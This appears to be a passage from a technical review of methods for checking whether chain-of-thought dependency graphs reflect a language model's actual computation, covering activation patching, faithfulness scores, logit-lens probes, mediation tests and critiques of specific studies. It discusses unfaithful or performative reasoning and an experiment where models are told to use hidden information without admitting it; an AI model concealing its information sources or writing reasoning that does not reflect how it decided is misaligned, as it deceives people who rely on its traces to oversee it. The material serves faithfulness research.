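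Differing from a randomised model's graph is a weak test, so a graph should also differ from the one that another trained model gives for the same text. If the two graphs match, the links may still be real, but they describe what any competent model would predict from the trace, not anything particular to the model that wrote it. Bogdan and colleagues compared receiver heads with those of base models, but they don't report a similar comparison for the links.

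A false trace could serve a similar purpose to shuffled labels, which have no exact counterpart here. To build one, a researcher takes sentences from many unrelated problems and arranges them in the usual order of set-up, plan, calculation and check. No sentence depends on the content of another, so any strong links the method finds show what proximity, stock phrases and format can produce by themselves.

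### A protocol for checking a chain

The table lists each check and the result that would count against a link, a chain or a method. Bogdan and colleagues, JeaniceK and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all scored links by intervening on traces. "Not run" means that none of them reports the check.

| Check | Result that counts against it | Nearest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the earlier sentence | The link shrinks to the level of unrelated pairs | Not run |
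| Match pairs for distance and shared words | The link ranks no higher than its matches | Not run |
| Shuffle scores within each distance | Shuffled matrices correlate as well as the real ones | Not run |
| Insert and delete irrelevant text | The link is no larger than the effect of the filler | Not run |
| Use replacements the model wrote | The link disappears | Bogdan and colleagues, with the later text rewritten too |
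| Remove all statements of a fact | A group outside the chain matters more than the chain's own link | Wei and colleagues, on random pairs only |
| Cut the trace another way | Links survive no more often than random ones | Not run |
| Randomise the model | The strongest links stay the same | Bogdan and colleagues, base models and receiver heads only |
| Score a false trace | It has as many strong links as a real one | Not run |

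Researchers should fix the cutoffs before looking at the chain, because almost any link can pass if they choose the comparison afterwards. They should also report how many links they tried. If each of the six links in the drug case's chain independently had a 90% chance of being real, there would be a 53% chance that all six were real.

For a trace of 144 sentences, scoring the original, a false trace, a randomised model, another trained model and a set of filler deletions takes about 720 forward passes, or some 3 million tokens. A full set of rollouts would take about ten times as much. Paraphrases and groups of restatements take more human effort, so it makes sense to use them only for the links that appear in the final chain.

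The checks also differ in how much they can rule out. A link that fails the paraphrase test should be removed from the graph, but the rest of the chain may still be valid. If the method gives the same strongest links for a randomised model, every graph it has produced is in doubt.

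## Testing chains against the model's actual computation

A link that passes all of these checks may still show only that changing one sentence changes the probability of another. To find out whether the model carried the content of the first sentence into the second, researchers have to look at the model's activations. They usually use activation patching, in which they run the model on two different inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other.

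### Copying activations between runs

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard version of this test. The experimenter runs the model once on an input it answers correctly and again on an altered input that makes it fail, copying one activation from the first run into the second. If this restores the correct answer, that activation carried information the model needed.

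We can also copy in the other direction. Suppose a second version of the pen question puts five pens in each box, so the model writes "So there are 15 pens". We copy the activations at "15" into the original run, at the position of "12", without changing the text, and let the model continue. If the model then writes "15 minus 5 is 10", it took the number from the activations at that position.

Predicting the exact answer in advance helps because a patch can affect a model for reasons unrelated to the step's content. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copied activations from runs with written reasoning into runs without it, on 32 arithmetic word problems. Activations from a different, randomly chosen question also brought some improvement, which the paper attributes to partly reusable patterns that support reasoning in general.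 An improvement is therefore weak evidence that the copied activations held the content of a particular step.

### Lookups with a predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built a task in which the model follows a series of facts about made-up names and every patch has a predicted result. A question might include the facts "The mentor of Dax is Wug", "The rival of Wug is Fep" and "The rival of Blik is Tove", and ask for the rival of Dax's mentor. The model writes "Step 1: Wug", then "Step 2: Fep", and answers Fep. In an altered version of the question, Dax's mentor is Blik, so the model writes "Step 1: Blik". The researchers copy the activations at "Blik" into the original run, at the position of "Wug", and let the model continue. If the model uses step 1 as it appears to, its answer should change to Tove.

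The questions needed between two and six lookups, with 50 questions at each length. The researchers kept only the runs in which the model answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. They patched the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token that every layer reads and adds to, at one layer at a time. For Qwen3-4B, with patches at layer 8, the results were:

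| What the experimenter changes | Answer becomes the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Activations at the stated step | 76.9% |
| Activations at a random position outside the steps | 11.3% |
| Activations at the underlying fact in the question | 83% |
| The text of the step | 88.2% |
| Activations after the model has answered | 0% |

The first figure comes from 851 patches and has a margin of 2.8 points. It is strong evidence that the model usually reads the name it has written and continues from there on this task.

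The paper also claims that the stated steps account for about 96% of the achievable effect, using the 83% rate for patching the underlying fact as the maximum. But 76.9% is only about 93% of that maximum, and even the slightly higher rate at layer 4 (78.3%) is only about 94% of it.

Patching a step had no effect from layer 20 of 36 onwards. This makes sense because later tokens draw on earlier positions at every layer. Once they have picked up the name in the lower layers, changing it in the step's higher layers no longer affects them.

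The same fact complicates the comparison with text editing. On matched items, 111 answers changed to the predicted one only under text editing and 14 only under patching, a gap of 11.4 points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps. But a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, so even a model that relied entirely on the stated step might keep its original answer under some patches. Patching every layer at that position would be almost the same as editing the text, because later tokens can access the position only through those layers. Part of the gap could therefore come from patching too few layers.

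Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. Patching changed the answer as predicted 54.8% of the time overall, falling from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane describe this as stated reasoning turning into narration as the task gets harder. Text editing scored 9 to 19 points higher than patching at every length, so it also fell, from at least 77% to at most 49%. With more lookups, the small model often failed to follow a changed step through to the end, whether the experimenters patched the step or edited its text. Ordinary mistakes in the later lookups may therefore also explain part of the drop.

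The task is about as favourable to dependency chains as possible. Each step has exactly one earlier step as its parent, whereas sentence 4 of the pen trace combines two earlier results. The prompt also specifies the format, and the model has to find the answer in the question's list of facts. The score depends only on the final answer. Checking whether the *next* step changes to the predicted name would test a single link.

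### How much of the dependence the content explains

Liu and colleagues use the model's output probabilities to test the arrows of semantic support, which run to each step from the earlier steps that suffice to derive it. For each token of a step, they compute the model's next-token distribution with the full history, with only the supporting steps, and with no earlier steps at all. The comparison gives two quantities for each step:

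D<sub>1</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( p<sub>t</sub> with full history ‖ p<sub>t</sub> with support only )

D<sub>2</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( p<sub>t</sub> with support only ‖ p<sub>t</sub> with no earlier steps ).

D<sub>1</sub> is the unsupported part of the dependence, and D<sub>2</sub> is the supported part. Suppose sentence 2 is the support for "12 minus 5 is 7". If removing sentences 1 and 3 gives a D<sub>1</sub> of 0.3, and removing sentence 2 as well gives a D<sub>2</sub> of 2.7, then the unfaithfulness score is the unsupported share, 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 2.7), or 10%.

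They tested the score by adding private information to the prompt and telling the model to use it without admitting that it had received it. In one version this was the model's own earlier answer, which the prompt said an expert considered correct. In another it was a list of subgoals from its earlier solution. For Qwen3-30B, the unsupported shares were:

| Dataset | Part scored | Ordinary prompt | Hidden answer | Hidden subgoals |
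|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |

The first two datasets contain mathematics problems, and the third contains questions that require combining facts from several sources. As Liu and colleagues expected, the hidden answer raised the score of the final answer, and the hidden subgoals raised the score of the trace as a whole.

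The hidden-answer result is clearer than the hidden-subgoals result. On MATH, the subgoals raised the score by 1.3 points when DeepSeek V4 Pro drew the graphs of semantic support. When GPT-6.1 Terra drew them, the gain nearly disappeared. The score went from 19.67% to 19.84%, a change well within the standard error of 0.4. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that their conclusions hold with either model.

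The score is a ratio that rises when D<sub>2</sub> falls, so a lower D<sub>2</sub> could explain the hidden-answer result even if the model's use of unsupported steps hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues describe the hint as an addition to the question, which all three distributions include. If the hint stays there during scoring, the model can predict the answer without its written steps, which lowers D<sub>2</sub>. Reporting D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> separately for each prompt would show whether this explains the result.

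The score also depends on the output format. When the prompt required numbered steps, each with a subgoal, some reasoning and a result, the unsupported share on MATH was about 18%. When the model wrote freely and DeepSeek V4 Pro divided the text afterwards, the share was 27.8%. This difference of about ten points is far larger than the change that either kind of hidden information produced on MATH, so the 18% figure partly reflects the format the prompt requires.

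Liu and colleagues also rearranged the steps of each trace into other orders that the graph allows and measured the unsupported share for each. On a scale from 0 (lowest unsupported share) to 1 (highest), the original order's average rank was 0.45, 0.36 and 0.52 on the three datasets, far from the most faithful. Some of the unsupported dependence may therefore arise because the model's output depends on whatever text surrounds a step, even in an order the model didn't generate.

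Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the score and whether the answer was right. They used Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when wrong answers tend to have higher scores than right ones. For the final answer's score, delta was −0.12, −0.12 and 0.25 on the three datasets, and for the whole trace's score it was 0.19, 0.15 and −0.18. The answer's score rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer (Spearman correlations of 0.60 to 0.80). This is partly expected, because if the model is almost certain of the answer with or without the unsupported steps, removing them can hardly change its predictions, and D<sub>1</sub> will be small.

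All of these results rely on a language model to draw the graph. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed closely on the arrows for the same responses, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95. The step format makes the arrows easier to draw by labelling each step's aim and conclusion. Only D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> connect the graphs to the model that wrote the text.

Another result supports using the graphs to shorten a trace. Liu and colleagues removed every step with no path to the answer and had the model answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. However, these models might be just as accurate without many of the steps that the graph keeps. Removing the same number of those steps instead would show whether the graph distinguishes the steps a model needs from those it doesn't.

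### Causes that the model never wrote

Every node in a sentence graph is a piece of text, so a conclusion that the model reached but didn't write down can't be in the graph. If the activations already encode the 7 by the end of the pen question, a graph that includes the question may have an arrow from it to sentence 4. That arrow would correctly show that sentence 4 depends on the question, but not that the model had already done the subtraction. A preference that the model acquired in training is even harder to show, because no text in the prompt or the trace corresponds to it.

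Li and colleagues, in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, use the logit lens to look for answers inside the model before they appear in the text. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to activations from inside the network, to show which tokens already have a high probability. At the end of each step, the researchers count the model as committed if the correct answer has a probability above 0.3, and check whether the trace has stated that answer yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine open models and seven benchmarks. The rate varied greatly by task, from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA.

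In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal probability barely changed during the step, as if the answer was already fixed and the model kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step in the same trace. The cutting test may be biased, though, because steps after the answer is fixed probably come later than average, so cutting there leaves more of the reasoning in place.

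A dependency graph could still have correct arrows between these late steps. If the model writes "Let me check that" and then does a check, the check depends on that sentence even if the answer depends on neither. But presenting a path through the check as the way the model reached its answer would be a mistake.

Li and colleagues also tried to show that the early signal causes the answer. They subtracted the direction in the activations that favours the answer token, which changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases. The 55% figure comes from 20 ProsQA questions with a 32-billion-parameter model. For each test, they tried subtracting at four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect. A strength of 1 removes the answer's component, but a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. Suppressing a token that strongly would probably stop a model from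 giving it as an answer, however the model had arrived at it.

Written reasoning can still be useful when the internal signal appears early. Across 35 model-benchmark combinations, writing out the reasoning tended to help most where the text and the internal signal agreed least (a correlation of −0.42). Li and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to ProsQA, where one model was right 98.3% of the time although its text and internal signal agreed on only 32.9% of steps.

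In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the unwritten content itself, using a sparse autoencoder, a helper network that breaks activations down into features. A model answers each question once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers find the features that are active at the answer in both runs, remove them from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

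Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. For Qwen3-8B on a set of logic questions, the shared features accounted for 96% of the drop caused by removing every feature active in the direct run. But the amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the effect. Examples with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median effect. A graph based on activation similarity would have the same weakness.

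In an example about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features included one for Chinese names written in Roman letters and another for translation from Chinese to English. The written reasoning mentioned neither. Wang and colleagues conclude that causally important concepts don't always appear in the text, but the evidence is a handful of case studies in which another model described the features. They also kept only the questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, where reasoning is least likely to matter. And because they examine only the activations at the answer, their method doesn't show which sentence influenced which.

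*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) also distinguishes a step's computation from its text, which it treats as the written form of that computation. It alters the model's parameters to disrupt the computation and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. A method like this might give a high score to a step that the model didn't need to write down.

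### Whether one step acts through another

The other limit concerns chains specifically. If a graph has a link from A to B and another from B to C, it is natural to read them as a path by which A influences C. The links don't establish that. Suppose a version of the pen trace contains these sentences:

- A: The owner calls the pens "markers".
- B: So there are 12 markers.
- C: 12 minus 5 is 7.

Deleting A makes the word "markers" in B less likely, and deleting B makes the "12" in C less likely. Both links are real, but nothing passes from A to C, because A supplies only a name to B and C uses only a number from B.

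A mediation test checks for this by changing A and B separately. In the original pen trace, we can put five pens in each box, in both the question and sentence 1, and take the sentence 2 that the model then writes, "So there are 15 pens". To find out whether sentence 1 affects sentence 4 through sentence 2, we measure the log probability of "12 minus 5 is 7" under all four combinations. With invented numbers, they might be:

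| Pens in each box | Sentence 2 | Log probability of "12 minus 5 is 7" |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 12 pens | −0.2 |
| Five | 12 pens | −0.4 |
| Four | 15 pens | −2.6 |
| Five | 15 pens | −4.2 |

The total effect, with both changed, is a drop of 4.0. The direct effect, with only the number in each box changed, is a drop of 0.2. The indirect effect, with only sentence 2 changed, is a drop of 2.4, and a chain through sentence 2 implies that this effect is large. The direct and indirect effects add up to 2.6 rather than 4.0 because the 15 influences the model more when the rest of the text agrees with it. In the "markers" example, the same test would replace B with "So there are 12 pens". C would hardly change, so the indirect effect would be close to zero.

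In a longer trace, A may also influence C through sentences other than B, so the experimenter has to keep those fixed. A chain of seven sentences, like the one from the drug case, contains five overlapping triples to test. Testing them would take little work for one chain, but neither Bogdan and colleagues nor JeaniceK and colleagues did so when they joined the links in their case studies.

The test can also be run by copying B's activations from the altered run instead of its words, which includes any influence that passes through B without changing its text. The lookup experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane is nearly such a test, with a fact in the question as A, the stated step as B and the answer as C. Patching the fact changes the answer as predicted 83% of the time, and patching only the step does so 76.9% of the time. The ratio of the two rates, 93%, is a rough estimate of how much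 of the fact's influence passes through the written step.

The mediation analysis in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* treats the whole trace as a single mediator, so it can't show which sentences carry a hint's effect.

### Edited rubrics, queries and code traces

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) run a mediation-style test on reasoning with a fixed structure. In one of their four tasks, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking rubric items as true or false and then giving a total. A fixed rule determines the total from the marked items, so when the experimenters change an item, they know what the new total should be. The other tasks use checklists for verifying claims, queries for checking statements against tables, and step-by-step records of the variables in a short program.

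The first score measures whether the model's decision matches its own structure. A stricter score requires the decision to match both before and after the edit. Averaged over 12 models, the stricter score was about 18 to 24 percentage points lower on three of the four tasks.

Simple errors would produce some of that gap, because the stricter score requires two correct results. If a model applies the rule correctly 83% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right both times in 69% of cases. On chemistry grading, Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, matched its rubric 83% of the time before the edit, 83% after it and 70% both times. That is almost exactly what independent errors would produce, so there is no sign that it ignored the edits on this task.

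On the code task, the same model fell from 74% before the edit to 17% after it, far too large a drop to be random error. The program was still in the prompt, and Somov and colleagues think that capable models compute the output from it and bypass the trace. Qwen3-8B's stricter score on this task stayed at 30% even when it was told to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, though one could argue that without that instruction a model *should* ignore a trace that contradicts the program.

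The gap shrank to less than 3 points in most cases when the model passed its structure to an external tool that applied the rule. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models often had trouble computing the decision. But the model only has to copy the structure into the tool here, so this test can't show how the model would use the structure when deciding for itself.

The code result matters for dependency graphs because a model can work from the question, which remains available to it, even when its trace contains a complete and correct chain of steps. The graph would need to include arrows from the question, and a test would need to edit the steps while leaving the question unchanged, as the code test did.

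### Contradicting or altering a single step

Researchers have also tested single steps in ordinary written reasoning. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a chain as sufficient to the extent that imposing it on the model produces the correct answer, and a step as necessary to the extent that corrupting it stops the model from reaching that answer.

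*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests each step by making small random changes to its numbers, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed too. In the pen trace, changing the 12 in sentence 2 might have no effect while sentence 1 is intact, because the model can multiply three by four again. If sentence 1 also has wrong numbers, the model can't recover the 12 from it, and changing the 12 may then affect the answer. The paper calls steps with little effect on the answer "decorative". Testing with the earlier numbers changed makes it less likely that a step is called decorative only because an earlier step contains the same information, though a copy in the question could still hide the step's effect.

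*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) replaced the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o-based agent with one that contradicted it, then had the agent rewrite everything after that step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the final answer had changed. The answer stayed effectively the same in 92% of cases on general knowledge, 96% on science and 20% on mathematics and logic. In one case, the agent started from a denial that humans cause global warming and still gave its original answer.

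Khanzadeh takes such results as proof that the agent's reasoning is theatre. But the agent could write new steps, and the paper reports that it often noticed and corrected the contradiction. Correcting a false premise is one way of using the written reasoning. Like a low resampling score, the result shows that the model could recover from that first step.

The paper's numbers are also hard to trust. It gives its sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another, with an overall rate of 76.7%. The category rates can't all come from 30 traces, because a rounded 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rounded 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of at least 35. The difference between mathematics and well-known facts is plausible, but this paper is weak evidence for its size.

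### Which models these tests cover

Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and the tests that intervene most directly on activations use the smallest ones:

| Study | Largest model tested | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Qwen3-4B | Copied activations at stated steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Removed features shared by two runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Compared predictions with parts of the text removed |
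| Li and colleagues | Two 32-billion-parameter models | Read and altered activations, and cut or replaced text |
| Somov and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Edited rubrics, queries and code traces |
| Khanzadeh | GPT-4o | Contradicted the first step |

Several of these models don't produce long reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions, whose solutions on MATH averaged about 600 tokens, and Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. The lookup task requires at most six short steps. None of these three studies examined a trace as long or as tangled as the average one in *Thought Anchors*, which has 144 sentences.

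None of the studies in the table tests the activations of a frontier model. Outsiders can't copy activations in a closed model, and Somov and colleagues note that researchers don't have enough control over the reasoning text of most closed models to edit it either. The only closed model in the table is GPT-4o, from 2024, and the only test on it changed text. Liu and colleagues used two recent closed models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only to draw graphs of what a smaller model had written.
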